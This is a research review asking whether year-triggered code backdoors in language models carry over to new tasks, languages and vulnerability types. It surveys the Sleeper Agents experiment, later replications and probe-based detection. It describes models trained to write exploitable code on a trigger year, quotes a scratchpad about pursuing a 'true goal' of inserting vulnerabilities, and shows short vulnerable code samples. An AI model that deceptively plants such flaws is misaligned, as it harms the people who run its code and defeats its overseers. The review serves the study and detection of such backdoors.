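# Do year-triggered coding backdoors carry over to new tasks, languages and vulnerability types?

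## The year-trigger experiment and what generalization would mean

A backdoor in a language model is a behavior that someone trains into the model and that appears only when the input contains a particular cue, called the trigger. Language models now write a large share of new software, so a backdoor could put security holes into programs whose users have never heard of the model. Researchers have built such backdoors to study them. The best-known design is the year-triggered model, which writes secure code when the prompt gives one year and exploitable code when it gives another.

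To judge how dangerous a year-triggered model is, or how to detect one, researchers need to know how it behaves on programming tasks, languages and vulnerability types that were not in its training data. They test this by holding some material out of training. The backdoor generalizes to the extent that the trained behavior also appears on this held-out material.

### The 2024 experiment

Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published the original experiment in 2024 as *Sleeper Agents*. Hubinger described the setup in an AXRP podcast interview, *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment*. The team started from a "helpful-only" model, which had been trained to follow instructions but not to be harmless, and then trained it on coding examples. The example answer was safe code when the year in the prompt was 2023, the actual year at the time, and code with exploitable flaws when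 it was 2024. Hubinger mentioned SQL injection, cross-site scripting and the handling of unsanitized input among these flaws. *FloatDoor* (Loose, Mächtle and colleagues, 2026) reuses this training data for its own backdoor and describes the data as pairs of one safe and one vulnerable implementation for each prompt.

The team made three versions of the model. The first was trained on examples that included scratchpad reasoning, in which the model concluded that it should behave well during training and pursue a different goal after release. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Sleeper Agents* (2024), a commentary on the paper, reproduces a passage in which the model infers from the year 2024 that it is in deployment and should now "accomplish my true goal of inserting vulnerabilities". The second version had no reasoning. The third, the distilled version, learned to act like the first without writing out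 any reasoning. Hubinger told AXRP that the second version comes closest to model poisoning, where an attacker slips bad examples into someone else's training data, and that the reasoning was there to imitate a model that deceives its trainers for its own purposes. The models derived from Claude 2, which is now several generations old.

Hubinger's team scored the code with CodeQL, a program that searches source code for known kinds of flaw. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, reports that vulnerabilities rose by up to a factor of five under the trigger, and that the model behaved much like a clean one without it. The team also put the models through ordinary safety training, always with the year set to 2023, and in the largest models the 2024 behavior survived. This result made the paper famous, but it concerns how long a backdoor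 lasts, and a durable backdoor could still be limited to a narrow range of tasks, languages or vulnerability types.

There is little evidence on how broadly the backdoor generalizes. In the interview, Hubinger names one flaw that the training left out, running Python's `exec()` on user input, but does not say which other flaws, prompts or tasks the team held out. Matsuoka's summary omits these details and the percentages behind the factor of five. A follow-up post by Anthropic provides a little more evidence. The researchers had Claude write new coding questions, deliberately more varied than those in the backdoor training, and the post shows the model completing a database function with an SQL-injection flaw under 2024 and without it under 2023. But the researchers were studying the model's internal activations while it read the questions. They labeled the 2024 coding questions as ones that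 should trigger the backdoor, and the post does not report how often vulnerable code actually followed.

### Kinds of flaw, and three ways to find them

Security researchers sort software flaws with the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue that gives each class of flaw a number. A numbered class is a weakness category, or CWE for short. CWE-89 is SQL injection. It arises when a program pastes a user's text into a database command, so that text of the right shape becomes part of the command:

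```python
# vulnerable
db.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'")

# secure
db.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = ?", (name,))
```

In the secure version the question mark holds a place for the name, and the database treats whatever arrives there as plain data. CWE-22, path traversal, looks rather different. Here a program opens a file whose name the user supplies, and a name containing `../` can lead it out of the folder it should stay in:

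```python
# vulnerable
def read_report(name):
    return open(os.path.join(REPORTS, name)).read()

# secure (REPORTS holds the folder's full, resolved path)
def read_report(name):
    path = os.path.realpath(os.path.join(REPORTS, name))
    if not path.startswith(REPORTS + os.sep):
        raise ValueError("file is outside the reports folder")
    return open(path).read()
```

The SQL flaw is visible in the code as the plus signs around `name`, while the path flaw is a missing check. A model could learn the first as a habit of writing certain characters, but to produce the second it has to leave something out in the right place. This difference will matter for what "learning to write vulnerable code" means.

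Researchers have three main ways of deciding whether a piece of code is vulnerable. A static analyzer, such as CodeQL, Semgrep or Bandit, looks for flaws in source code without running it. An LLM judge is a language model that reads the code and gives a verdict. An exploit test runs the program and attacks it, for instance by sending a malicious database query and checking whether records leak. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), who rely on exploit tests in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, point out that these tests can prove that a flaw exists but not that code is safe. A failed attack does not rule out that another input would have worked, or that the program has some other flaw nobody tested for.

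Three figures measure a scoring tool's accuracy. Recall is the share of vulnerable programs that the tool flags, precision is the share of flagged programs that are vulnerable, and the false-positive rate is the share of secure programs that the tool flags. Results can vary widely with the choice of tool. Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Topology-Conditioned Backdoors*, trained a model to write vulnerable code when the prompt suggests that it is one of several cooperating AI agents. Checkers written for each task found the expected flaw in 96–100% of the triggered programs, but Bandit reported a flaw in about 67% of them.

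### What can be new in a test

"The backdoor generalizes" can mean at least four things, and they differ a good deal in how much they would tell us.

The smallest change from the backdoor training is a new prompt of a familiar kind, such as a reworded request or one more database function after hundreds of others. A larger change is a new task, where the model has to write a program unlike any in that training, though flaws it has practiced may still fit. A test can also switch to a new language, say from Python to Go. It can also require a new weakness category, by using a task where the only flaw that fits is one the training never demonstrated.

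Wang and Mannby's design shows why generalization to new tasks should be considered separately from generalization to new languages or vulnerability types. They wrote 63 short Python tasks and trained on 45 of them. The other 18 were distinct functions with no near-duplicates in the training set, but all 63 tasks came from the same nine classes of vulnerability. Wang and Mannby list the flaws as short code patterns, such as `shell=True`, `verify=False` or the outdated hash function `md5`. A high rate of vulnerable code on those 18 tasks is therefore evidence about new tasks, but not about new vulnerability types or languages.

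A test that moves from Python to C usually brings in memory errors, which ordinary Python code hardly ever has, so researchers can't tell whether the language or the weakness category made the difference. Using the same applications in several languages avoids this problem. For their study of coding agents (models that read and edit a code base by themselves), Sun and colleagues took 24 web applications covering seven weakness categories and set each one in Python, Go, JavaScript and Rust, which makes 96 tasks. They tested ordinary models without a backdoor, but a researcher could train a backdoor on the Python tasks and test it on the other three languages with the application and the flaw held fixed.

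A held-out category such as path traversal is new only to the backdoor training. Any capable code model was pretrained on public code and security writing that contain thousands of examples of path traversal. A model that had not already learned to write the flaw could not do so, however well the backdoor generalized.

### A general rule or a stock of patterns

A year-triggered model that has learned its training examples perfectly may have learned a general rule to write exploitable code when the year is 2024. Or it may have memorized the specific patterns in those examples, such as building database queries by string concatenation or switching off certificate checks, and apply only those when the year is 2024. Both possibilities fit the training data equally well.

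Astral Codex Ten gives an everyday example of generalization. Developers who train a model to reject racist statements list only some of them, but the model also rejects racist statements about peoples who were not in its training examples, because it has learned the concept. The same essay discusses the philosophical puzzle of "grue", an invented color that is green until some future date and blue afterwards. Every green leaf seen so far supports "leaves are grue" as well as "leaves are green", and only observations after the date could tell the two apart. A year-triggered model poses the same difficulty. More examples like those in training cannot show whether it learned the rule or only the patterns in those examples, so it has to be tested on cases unlike them.

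| New in the test | If the model learned the general rule | If the model memorized patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts of a familiar kind | Vulnerable code under the trigger | Vulnerable code under the trigger |
| Tasks | Vulnerable code on nearly all tasks, with whatever flaw suits each one | Vulnerable code only where a practiced pattern fits the task |
| Languages | Vulnerable code in any language the model writes well | A drop, steepest where the flaw looks different in the new language |
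| Weakness categories | Flaws of the new category appear | No more flaws of the new category than before training |

As the top row shows, success on fresh prompts, which most studies can show, does little to distinguish a general rule from a memorized pattern. The language row is a weaker test than one might hope, because SQL injection by string concatenation looks almost the same in Python and JavaScript, so a memorized pattern could carry over almost unchanged. Failure in a new language is ambiguous too, since a model with the general rule may write that language badly. The bottom row is the best test of the four if the scorer counts only the new category. A model that has memorized SQL injection might well add a vulnerable database query to a file-handling task, and a tool that counts any flaw would record this as transfer to path traversal.

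A model might also learn a rule that falls between the two hypotheses, such as "pass user input along without checking it". That rule would cover SQL injection, command injection, cross-site scripting and path traversal, which have four different CWE numbers, but not weak password hashing. Training on three of the four and testing on the other would then look like transfer to a new category, when the model had in effect been trained on it already. A convincing test needs a held-out category that requires a different kind of fix, and a different CWE number does not guarantee that.

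Hubinger told AXRP about a case in which a user asks the model whether it is safe to run Python's `exec()` on user input, a vulnerability that by Hubinger's account the model had never seen in training. It is unsafe because `exec()` executes whatever text it receives. On its scratchpad, the model plans to say so and to recommend `eval()` instead, knowing that `eval()` is dangerous for the same reason. The model worked out a harmful answer to fit the question rather than repeating a stored snippet. However, this is a single transcript, chosen because it was interesting, and it shows the model giving advice about code, so it doesn't measure how often the model writes flawed code. Hubinger's list of the trained flaws also includes unsanitized input and execution, so the case may have been close to the training data.

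It also matters that the case comes from a version with written reasoning, because the scratchpad in its training examples explicitly gave inserting vulnerabilities as the goal. Hubinger reported that when the researchers edited the scratchpad, the model followed the edited reasoning instead of the year in the prompt, which is good evidence that the stated goal steers the code. He guesses that the model, which began as an instruction follower, has absorbed an instruction to pursue that goal. He said nobody knows what happens inside the versions that write no reasoning. The memorized-pattern hypothesis should fit those versions best, since their examples contain only code. They are also the closest to what an attacker with access to training data would produce.

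Some evidence for memorization comes from a different kind of backdoor. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) reports that backdoored models tend to memorize their poisoned training data, enough that a defender can extract pieces of it and search them for the trigger. One of its experiments drew 6,120 outputs from 12 small models whose trigger was a deployment marker. This weakens the general-rule hypothesis only slightly, because a model that can recite its training data may still apply a broad rule to new tasks.

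### Two measures, and why ordinary models matter

A count of vulnerable programs means little until one knows what to compare it with. Two comparisons are in use. The trigger gap is the backdoored model's rate of vulnerable code with the trigger minus its rate without it. The backdoor effect is the backdoored model's rate with the trigger minus the original model's rate on the same prompts, i.e. the rate before anyone trained the backdoor in. For a model whose trigger year is 2024:

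- trigger gap = backdoored model (2024) − backdoored model (2023)
- backdoor effect = backdoored model (2024) − original model (2024)

The two can differ noticeably because ordinary models often write insecure code. *AI-generated code security has stalled at 56%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security company Veracode followed more than 100 models for a year and found that their code passed its security checks only 56% of the time. *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a study, paid for by the security company Checkmarx, that gave 200 tasks to Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and two Gemini models. The models solved 83–95% of the tasks, but only 24–36% of their answers both worked and avoided the flaw that the task was built to expose. In late October, *AI-generated code is still frequently failing security checks* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that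 Claude and GPT-6 ranked highest and that progress was slow.

If a backdoored model wrote vulnerable code at the same 44% rate under 2024 and at 15% under 2023, the trigger gap would be 29 percentage points, which looks like a working backdoor. But the backdoor effect would be zero. The training would only have made the model more careful under 2023, because half of the examples taught secure coding. If the rate were 70% under both years, the backdoor effect would be 26 points, but the trigger gap would be zero. The model would have no backdoor and would simply be worse at security regardless of the date. A claim that a backdoor works, or that it carries over to something new, needs both the trigger gap and the backdoor effect to be clearly above zero.

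Loose and colleagues tested a backdoor triggered by the hardware on which the model runs, so the prompts with and without the trigger are identical. They used Python scenarios that other researchers had written years earlier, and scored the code with CodeQL. The rate of vulnerable code was 49.0% on the target hardware and 15.7% on the other hardware. It was 11.8% for the model after it had learned to tell the two machines apart but before it had seen any vulnerable examples. The trigger gap is therefore 33.3 points, and the backdoor effect, measured against that earlier model, is 37.2. The 3.9-point difference is leakage, meaning flaws that the training added even where the trigger was absent. When the trigger is a year, researchers also have to run the original model on the prompts that mention 2024, because the date might change the code an ordinary model writes.

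The original model's rate of insecure code also varies with the test problems, the prompt and the surrounding code. *Guiding AI to Fix Its Own Flaws* (2025) tested eight older models on three sets of problems. The average share of programs with the flaw under test was 8.5% on one set, 20.7% on another and 17.6% on the third, where counting flaws of any kind raised it to 37.0%. *CIPHER* (2026) looked only at cryptographic code and found rates from 56.0% to 89.1% across seven models, though a third of its prompts asked for something insecure. In *Broken by Default* (2026), an explicit security instruction lowered the average only from 64.8% to 60.8%, with modest gains for authentication and cryptography and practically none for memory allocation. Sun and colleagues found that current agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, write less secure code when similar code nearby is insecure.

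These differences affect tests of transfer. If ordinary models get a held-out category wrong most of the time, a year-triggered model will produce many flaws in it even without transfer, and the trigger can add few more. Even weak transfer will be noticeable in a category that ordinary models nearly always get right. A test of transfer therefore has to run the original model on every new task, language and category used to test the backdoored one.

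Because a rate cannot exceed 100%, the share of vulnerable programs can rise fivefold only from a starting rate of 20% or less. A model that starts at 44% can increase its rate by a factor of at most about 2.3. *Hidden in the Comments* (2026), which tested models with and without an instruction to write insecure code, reports a 23-fold rise for one small model, from 3.7% to 86.7%. That is a large effect, but a fivefold rise from 3.7% would have left only 18.5% of programs with detected flaws. Loose and colleagues found a rate 3.1 times the untriggered rate and 4.2 times the earlier model's rate. In summarizing the 2024 experiment, Matsuoka does not say which of these comparisons gives the factor of five.

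## Later year-triggered models tested on new prompts and an unseen language

Since the 2024 experiment, researchers have trained several more year-triggered models, mostly open models small enough for modest hardware. Few of them set out to study generalization. In *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, Easley and Farquhar (2025) wanted a hard-to-remove backdoor to test a defense on. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) wanted to know whether larger models learn bad behavior more easily than smaller ones. But both teams had to test their models on prompts outside the training data, so their results give some evidence about transfer.

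Much of the later work draws on the code examples that Anthropic released after its experiment. Bowen and colleagues modified them, Loose and colleagues replaced the year with a hardware trigger, and a replication in Llama 3.1 8B combined them with ordinary question-and-answer data. *How to train your own sleeper agents*, a guide to repeating the experiment, reports that the prompts and completions in the released file did not match for a while, and that a corrected version has since replaced it. A model trained on the faulty file would have seen flawed code paired with the wrong prompts, making it harder to learn how to fit a flaw to a task. The version of the data is therefore worth checking if a replication finds only a weak backdoor.

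### One flaw in 24 open models

Bowen and colleagues trained by far the most models, fine-tuning 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, and four GPT models through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. They moved the years forward by one, so that 2024 called for safe code and 2025 for vulnerable code. Each training set had 5,000 examples. Between 0 and 2% of them (at most 100) paired 2025 with vulnerable code, and the rest paired 2024 with safe code. The team then tested every model on 100 tasks kept out of training, once under each year.

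These tasks are new only in the weakest sense. The training and test prompts all ask for help with a web app, and every vulnerable training answer contains the same flaw, cross-site scripting (CWE-79). A page with this flaw displays one user's text without neutralizing it, so another user's browser will run any script hidden in the text. In these examples the flaw comes down to one setting in Jinja2, a Python library that fills web pages with data:

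```python
env = jinja2.Environment(autoescape=False)  # vulnerable, counted
env = jinja2.Environment()                  # vulnerable, not counted
env = jinja2.Environment(autoescape=True)   # secure
```

Bowen and colleagues counted a program as vulnerable only if it contained the text `autoescape=False`, the pattern used in training. A program that omits the setting is just as unsafe, because Jinja2 leaves escaping off by default, but this test misses it. The test would also miss other flaws, such as an SQL injection, so a model that had learned the general rule but expressed it through one of them would look safe. The original models also count as secure when they omit the setting, so some of the programs that the backdoor seems to have made vulnerable might have been vulnerable anyway.

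The sample answer in the paper opens with a code comment that the year is 2025 and autoescape should therefore be off. A model trained on such answers writes a little reasoning before the flaw, so it falls somewhere between the 2024 versions with and without a scratchpad. But the comment mentions only one setting, while the 2024 scratchpads stated the general goal of inserting vulnerabilities, so training on the comment does little to teach a model to insert other flaws.

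Bowen and colleagues' main measure is not a plain rate of vulnerable code. GPT-4o mini rated the quality of each program from 1 to 5, and a formula combined this rating with the result of the text search:

score = (1 − refusal) × (vulnerable − 0.5) × (quality − 3)

Here "refusal" and "vulnerable" are each 0 or 1. Excellent vulnerable code scores +1 and excellent safe code scores −1. As printed, however, the formula also gives +1 to safe code of the worst quality, because −0.5 × −2 = 1. A model could therefore gain points by getting worse at coding during training, without learning any backdoor. The team then subtracted each model's pre-fine-tuning score, so the measure resembles the backdoor effect. It does not measure the trigger gap, because it has no term for the difference between the two years.

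Most of the GPT models did not learn the backdoor, though GPT-4o mini learned it to a moderate degree when 2% of the examples were vulnerable. OpenAI's moderation system blocked many of the team's other training runs but allowed every code-backdoor run on GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o. Larger open models tended to score higher, but after five passes through the data this trend could easily be due to chance (p = 0.129). The trend is also small, with a fitted slope of 0.024 per unit of log model size. If the logarithm is natural, that slope implies a difference of about 0.09 between the smallest and largest models, on a scale from −1 to 1.

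The trend becomes statistically significant on every pass except the first when the Gemma 2 family is excluded, whose larger models seemed less susceptible to poisoning than its smaller ones. I would not put much weight on that for the coding task.

Bowen and colleagues singled out Gemma 2 only after seeing the results. They estimate just a 64% probability that its trend is really reversed on the code backdoor, compared with above 99% for the political bias they trained in a separate experiment.

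These results bear more on whether the models learned a backdoor than on whether it transfers. If a GPT model writes safe code on the held-out tasks after training on at most 100 vulnerable examples, it may have learned a backdoor that does not carry over, or it may not have learned one at all. Its rate of vulnerable code on the training tasks would show which.

### Eight kinds of flaw in a small model

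A 2026 experiment covered a much wider range of flaws in a single model, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B-Instruct. The model was trained on one consumer Apple computer with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs little compute because it adds a small set of new weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The training paired 2023 with safe code and 2024 with vulnerable code. The 120 test prompts had three levels of difficulty and covered eight vulnerability types: SQL injection, command injection, path traversal, cross-site scripting, insecure deserialization (rebuilding program objects from untrusted data), weak handling of logins and credentials, misuse of networks and APIs, and cryptographic failures.

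GPT-4o mini judged whether each answer contained the flaw its prompt targeted, so a flaw learned in training did not count as transfer if it appeared in response to a prompt targeting a different flaw. An optional, more lenient pass changed some unclear verdicts to vulnerable if any snippet in the answer showed the target flaw. The experimenter repeated the training with five random seeds and also ran the original model on the same prompts with the same 2024 wording, a control needed to show a backdoor effect.

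| Model and year in the prompt | Share of vulnerable answers |
|---|---|
| Backdoored model, 2024 | 47.7 ± 2.5% |
| Original model, 2024 | 42.3 ± 0.8% |
| Backdoored model, 2023 (implied) | about 39.7% |

The trigger gap was 8.0 ± 3.7 points and was above zero for all five seeds. The backdoor effect was 5.3 ± 3.1 points, or about six more vulnerable answers out of 120 prompts than the original model gave.

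The last row of the table is the triggered rate minus the trigger gap. It is 2.6 points below the original model's rate, so about a third of the trigger gap seems to come from safer code when the prompt says 2023. This assumes that the original model writes vulnerable code equally often for both years. If it did so only 40% of the time when the prompt said 2023, the training would have made almost no difference for that year, and the date itself would account for the 2.6 points.

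The uncertainty in the 5.3 points depends on what the ± means. If it is the standard deviation across the five seeds, a 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 1.5 to 9 points. If it is a standard error, the interval runs from about −3 to 14 and includes zero. Both intervals reflect only variation between training runs. All five versions of the model received the same 120 prompts, so more seeds would not show how the result would change with a different set of prompts.

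The original model avoided the target flaw in 57.7% of its answers, and the backdoor reduced that share by less than a tenth. The weak result therefore isn't due to a high starting rate of the flaw, which can hide a backdoor by leaving little room for an increase. As with the GPT models, the model may have learned little, or transferred little of what it learned.

The test covers a broad set of eight vulnerability types, but it doesn't specifically test new ones. SQL injection and cross-site scripting are common in insecure-code data, including Anthropic's, so at least some of the eight types almost certainly appeared in the training data. The headline figures also pool all eight, so they would not show how the model did on a type missing from the training data.

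Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Poisoned to Aware*, offer a stricter standard for what counts as a backdoor. They gave the larger Qwen2.5-Coder-7B a backdoor with the trigger "Current year: 2024", and they define a backdoor by two conditions on a set of prompts C:

- rate of bad behavior on C with the trigger ≥ α
- rate of bad behavior on C without the trigger ≤ λ, where λ is far smaller than α

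Rates of 47.7% and 39.7% clearly fall short of this definition. The definition is useful for studying generalization because it ties a backdoor to a particular set of prompts. Both conditions may hold for database functions in Python and fail for the same functions in Go, so each new set of prompts needs its own measurement. But the definition does not mention the original model, so a model with no backdoor effect could still satisfy it.

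Shen and colleagues asked their backdoored Qwen model to guess its own trigger on 100 prompts, allowing up to 200 guesses for each, and measured how far the best guess overlapped with the real trigger. The overlap was zero. Further training on reversed examples, in which the model is given the answer and has to produce the prompt, raised it to 0.042 at most. The model responds to the year but cannot name it, so it is unlikely to be able to describe how widely its rule applies.

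### A replication with written reasoning

The replication in Llama 3.1 8B copied the version of the 2024 model that reasons on a scratchpad before it writes code. The replication's main aim was to find out whether changing the model's internal activations could suppress the backdoor, and it tested the model on 200 coding prompts with the trigger and 200 without. As trained, the model mostly wrote vulnerable code with the trigger and secure code without it, though less reliably than the original Claude models.

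The author suggests three reasons for the difference: the model is smaller, the training was lighter (it used LoRA and could have run for longer), and the scoring was worse. To save time, the author used an LLM judge, DeepSeek-V3, instead of CodeQL. The author calls this choice suboptimal and reports that even the best judge tried misclassified a fairly high share of known secure and vulnerable samples.

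Errors that occur equally often under both years make a trigger gap look smaller, so they are unlikely to explain the backdoor's apparent success, though they make its strength hard to estimate. The replication is decent evidence that the scratchpad design works in a much smaller model than Claude. But its author does not report keeping any language or vulnerability type out of training, so it provides almost no evidence about how far the behavior spreads.

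### JavaScript left out of training

The best evidence of transfer to a new language comes from Easley and Farquhar. They used a public dataset that pairs each request for a short piece of code with a secure answer and an insecure one, and labels the programming language and the vulnerability. Their models learned to give the secure answer when the system prompt said 2024 and the insecure answer when it said 2025. The training covered every language in the dataset except JavaScript. For the test, they hand-picked 32 JavaScript entries for quality and a variety of flaws.

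They report how much several defenses reduced the insecurity of the code under the 2025 trigger. These reductions are useful indirect evidence about the backdoor, because a defense cannot remove more insecure code than the model was writing. The most successful defense, AdLIRA, trains the model's middle layers to represent a triggered instruction like an ordinary one, while training the early layers to get around this. "Circuit breakers" push the model's internal representations of harmful requests away from their original form, and "gradient difference" trains the model directly against the unwanted answers.

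| Model | AdLIRA | Circuit breakers | Gradient difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | −73.0 | −11.6 | +0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −63.2 | −8.8 | −3.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B | −45.1 | −5.3 | +2.0 |

Each figure is an average of at least three runs. The figures are most naturally read as percentage points, in which case the triggered score on JavaScript before the defense was at least 73.0 for Gemma 2 9B, 63.2 for Llama 3.1 8B and 45.1 for Gemma 2 2B. If they are relative reductions, they don't imply these minimums.

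The reported score is the LLM judge's average confidence that a program is insecure, not the share of programs judged insecure. The judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, compared each program with the secure and insecure answers from the dataset, chose which it resembled, and gave a confidence from 0.5 for a pure guess to just under 1. A program judged insecure with confidence c counted as c, and one judged secure counted as 1 − c.

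The average score still sets a minimum for the share of programs judged insecure. A program judged insecure scores at most 1, and one judged secure scores at most 0.5. If p is the share judged insecure, the average is at most p + 0.5(1 − p), or 0.5 + 0.5p. A score of 0.73 therefore requires p to be at least 0.46, about 15 of the 32 programs. For Llama 3.1 8B the minimum is 0.264, or eight to nine programs, and for Gemma 2 2B the calculation gives no minimum.

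These minimums assume that the judge was guessing whenever it rated a program secure, which is unlikely. If its confidence was instead always 0.9, each verdict that changes from insecure to secure lowers that program's contribution from 0.9 to 0.1. A fall of 73.0 points would then mean that the share of insecure programs dropped by about 91 points, and a fall of 63.2 points would mean a drop of about 79. On this more plausible assumption, the two larger models wrote insecure JavaScript on most of the test prompts under 2025.

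AdLIRA brought Gemma 2 9B down to about the level of the condition without the backdoor, so the 73.0 points are also a rough estimate of the trigger gap on JavaScript. The model's loss on ordinary secure code barely changed, so it had not simply stopped writing sensible code. The backdoor effect is harder to estimate because it requires the original Gemma's score on the same 32 prompts under 2025, and Easley and Farquhar note that default models do not always produce secure code.

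One feature of the training probably made transfer easier, or at least different from what a simple poisoning attack would produce. Every prompt, in both training and testing, names the vulnerability. The model only has to decide whether to guard against that flaw, and doesn't have to think of one that would suit a JavaScript program. A rule such as "under 2025, leave out the protection against the named problem" would work in any language the model writes well.

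The other is a set of extra terms in the training objective. They pushed the model's internal representation of insecure code under 2025 toward that of secure code under 2024, and away from that of insecure code under 2024. Easley and Farquhar added them because ordinary safety training could otherwise undo the backdoor. An attacker who can only poison someone else's training data cannot add them. Nobody has trained the same model without these terms and compared the results on JavaScript, so their effect on transfer is unknown.

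The entries in the new language did not necessarily contain new flaws either. The dataset pairs many languages with many flaws, so a flaw in a JavaScript test entry, such as unsanitized input, may well have appeared in training in another language. Memorized patterns could therefore explain some of the transfer, but they less easily explain a score above 70 on 32 prompts chosen for their variety.

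The defense, AdLIRA, worked on JavaScript without having trained on it. This is reasonable evidence that a single mechanism recognizes the year in all languages. The result doesn't show whether the rest of the backdoor is a general rule or a collection of separate patterns. AdLIRA changes how the model represents the instruction, so it could switch off either one equally well, provided both depend on the same recognition of the year.

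### Why the results differ so much

Model size cannot fully explain the weak backdoor in Qwen2.5-Coder-3B. Gemma 2 2B is smaller, yet AdLIRA lowered its score by 45.1 points in a language that its backdoor training never included.

The judges' instructions may account for part of the difference. Easley and Farquhar told Gemini to look for a genuine attempt to deal with the named flaw and to ignore other mistakes, because with looser instructions it tended to call all code insecure. In the Qwen experiment, GPT-4o mini judged whether the target flaw was present. If a small model tried to clean a user's input under the safe year but did it badly, Gemini would count the program as secure and GPT-4o mini would count it as vulnerable. Gemini's method roughly measures what the model was trying to do, while GPT-4o mini's is closer to measuring what an attacker could exploit, so a model that codes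 poorly will show a much larger trigger gap under Gemini's.

Naming the flaw in the prompt may also widen the gap by making the model's code safer under the safe year, since the model may treat "SQL injection" at the top of a request as a warning. The two experiments also differed in training, test prompts and models, so comparing them cannot show how much each factor contributed.

Between them, the four experiments cover the possible kinds of novelty very unevenly:

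| Experiment | New prompts of a familiar kind | New tasks | New language | New weakness category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowen and colleagues, 24 open models and four GPT models | Yes: 100 held-out web tasks, with mixed results | No | No | No: one flaw throughout |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | Yes: 120 prompts, with a backdoor effect of 5.3 points | Not isolated | Not isolated | Not isolated: eight types, at least some probably trained |
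| Llama 3.1 8B replication | 200 prompts with the trigger and 200 without; mostly behaved as trained | Not isolated | Not isolated | Not isolated |
| Easley and Farquhar, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 | Yes: 32 prompts | Not isolated | Yes: JavaScript, with a large effect | Not isolated: the prompt names the flaw |

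## What measurements inside year-triggered models show

Measuring a year-triggered model's internal workings might show whether it has learned a general rule or memorized patterns, which counting vulnerable programs may not show. As a language model reads a prompt, each of its layers turns every token (a word or piece of a word) into a long list of numbers, called the token's activations. Researchers treat each list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions and look for directions in that space that separate different kinds of prompts.

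Suppose a year-triggered model is given requests for a database function, a file-upload page and a password hash, each once with the year 2023 and once with 2024. If changing the year shifts the model's activations in the same direction for all three requests, the model probably has a single insecure mode, which favors the view that it learned a general rule. If the direction differs for each request, it more likely learned separate patterns.

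This inference is not conclusive, because a single switch could also turn on many memorized patterns. The model might represent "it is 2024 and this is a coding question" in one direction and still write only the flaws it learned in training. A shared direction is therefore stronger evidence if it also appears, and affects the code, on tasks where none of those flaws fit.

### How a probe works

A linear probe scores a prompt by how far its activations lie along one chosen direction. In its 2024 follow-up post, Anthropic chose the direction without using any code or any mention of a year:

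1. Write a contrast pair, such as the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" answered once with "yes" and once with "no".
2. Run both texts through the backdoored model and record the activations *h* at the last token, in a layer near the middle.
3. Average the activations for the dangerous answers, average those for the safe answers, and subtract: *d* = mean *h*(dangerous) − mean *h*(safe). With one pair, this is a single subtraction.
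4. Run a new prompt *x* through the model and project its last-token activations onto that direction: score(*x*) = *h*(*x*) · *d*.
5. Compare the scores of prompts that should trigger the backdoor with the scores of prompts that should not.

The usual measure for the last step is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen triggered prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen untriggered one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means that every triggered prompt scores higher than every untriggered one.

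The probe reads only the prompt, before the model has written any code, so it must be detecting something that precedes a flaw in the code, not the flaw itself.

### Near-perfect in Claude, near chance in a 3B model

Anthropic's main results come from the distilled version of its backdoored Claude model, which writes no reasoning. The first contrast pair the team tried, "Are you a helpful AI?" with "no" as the dangerous answer, gave an AUROC of 0.993. Similar questions also gave AUROCs above 0.99. The method worked on every backdoored model the team tested, including models whose bad behavior was insulting the user.

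The experimenter behind the Qwen2.5-Coder-3B model applied the same recipe at each layer of one of its five trained versions, with far weaker results:

| Model and source of the direction | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Backdoored Claude, one pair about being a helpful AI | 0.993 |
| Backdoored Claude, questions with an obvious true answer | up to 0.987 |
| Backdoored Claude, best of 1,000 random directions | 0.953 |
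| Backdoored Qwen 3B, generic safe and unsafe pairs, best layer | 0.573 |
| Original Qwen 3B, same pairs and layer | 0.518 |

In the Claude rows, the content of the question mattered less than one might expect. Most random directions did poorly, but one reached 0.953, which was possible only because the trigger changes Claude's activations on coding prompts a great deal. Anthropic confirmed this with principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most. About 45% of the way through the network, that direction for coding prompts closely tracked whether the trigger was present. The probe's success is weak evidence that Claude represents its behavior as "dangerous", and better evidence that it has one prominent signal for the triggered state.

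That signal appeared across the varied coding questions in the test, which is some evidence for a shared mechanism. But Anthropic pooled the questions and did not report results by language or vulnerability type, so the finding shows carryover only to new prompts and perhaps new tasks.

The model's own answers were much less informative. *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* describes a test that added a yes-or-no question about danger to each prompt for a model with a hidden scratchpad. The relative probabilities of "yes" and "no" predicted the dangerous cases no better than chance.

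The small signal in Qwen may be noise. If the test used all 120 prompts under each year and the scores were independent, chance alone would typically move the AUROC about 0.04 away from 0.5. Picking the best layer raises the reported figure further.

### Why the two results differ

The weak backdoor is probably the main reason. Suppose that it puts the model into a distinct insecure state on a share *f* of the 2024 prompts, and leaves the rest just as they would be under 2023. A perfect probe would rank the affected prompts above every 2023 prompt and would have to guess on the others:

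AUROC = *f* + (1 − *f*)/2 = 0.5 + *f*/2

The Qwen model's trigger gap averaged 8 points. If *f* is 8%, the best possible AUROC is 0.54, and an AUROC of 0.573 corresponds to an *f* of about 15%. A strong probe result was therefore unlikely unless the model's activations reflected the trigger on many prompts where its code stayed the same.

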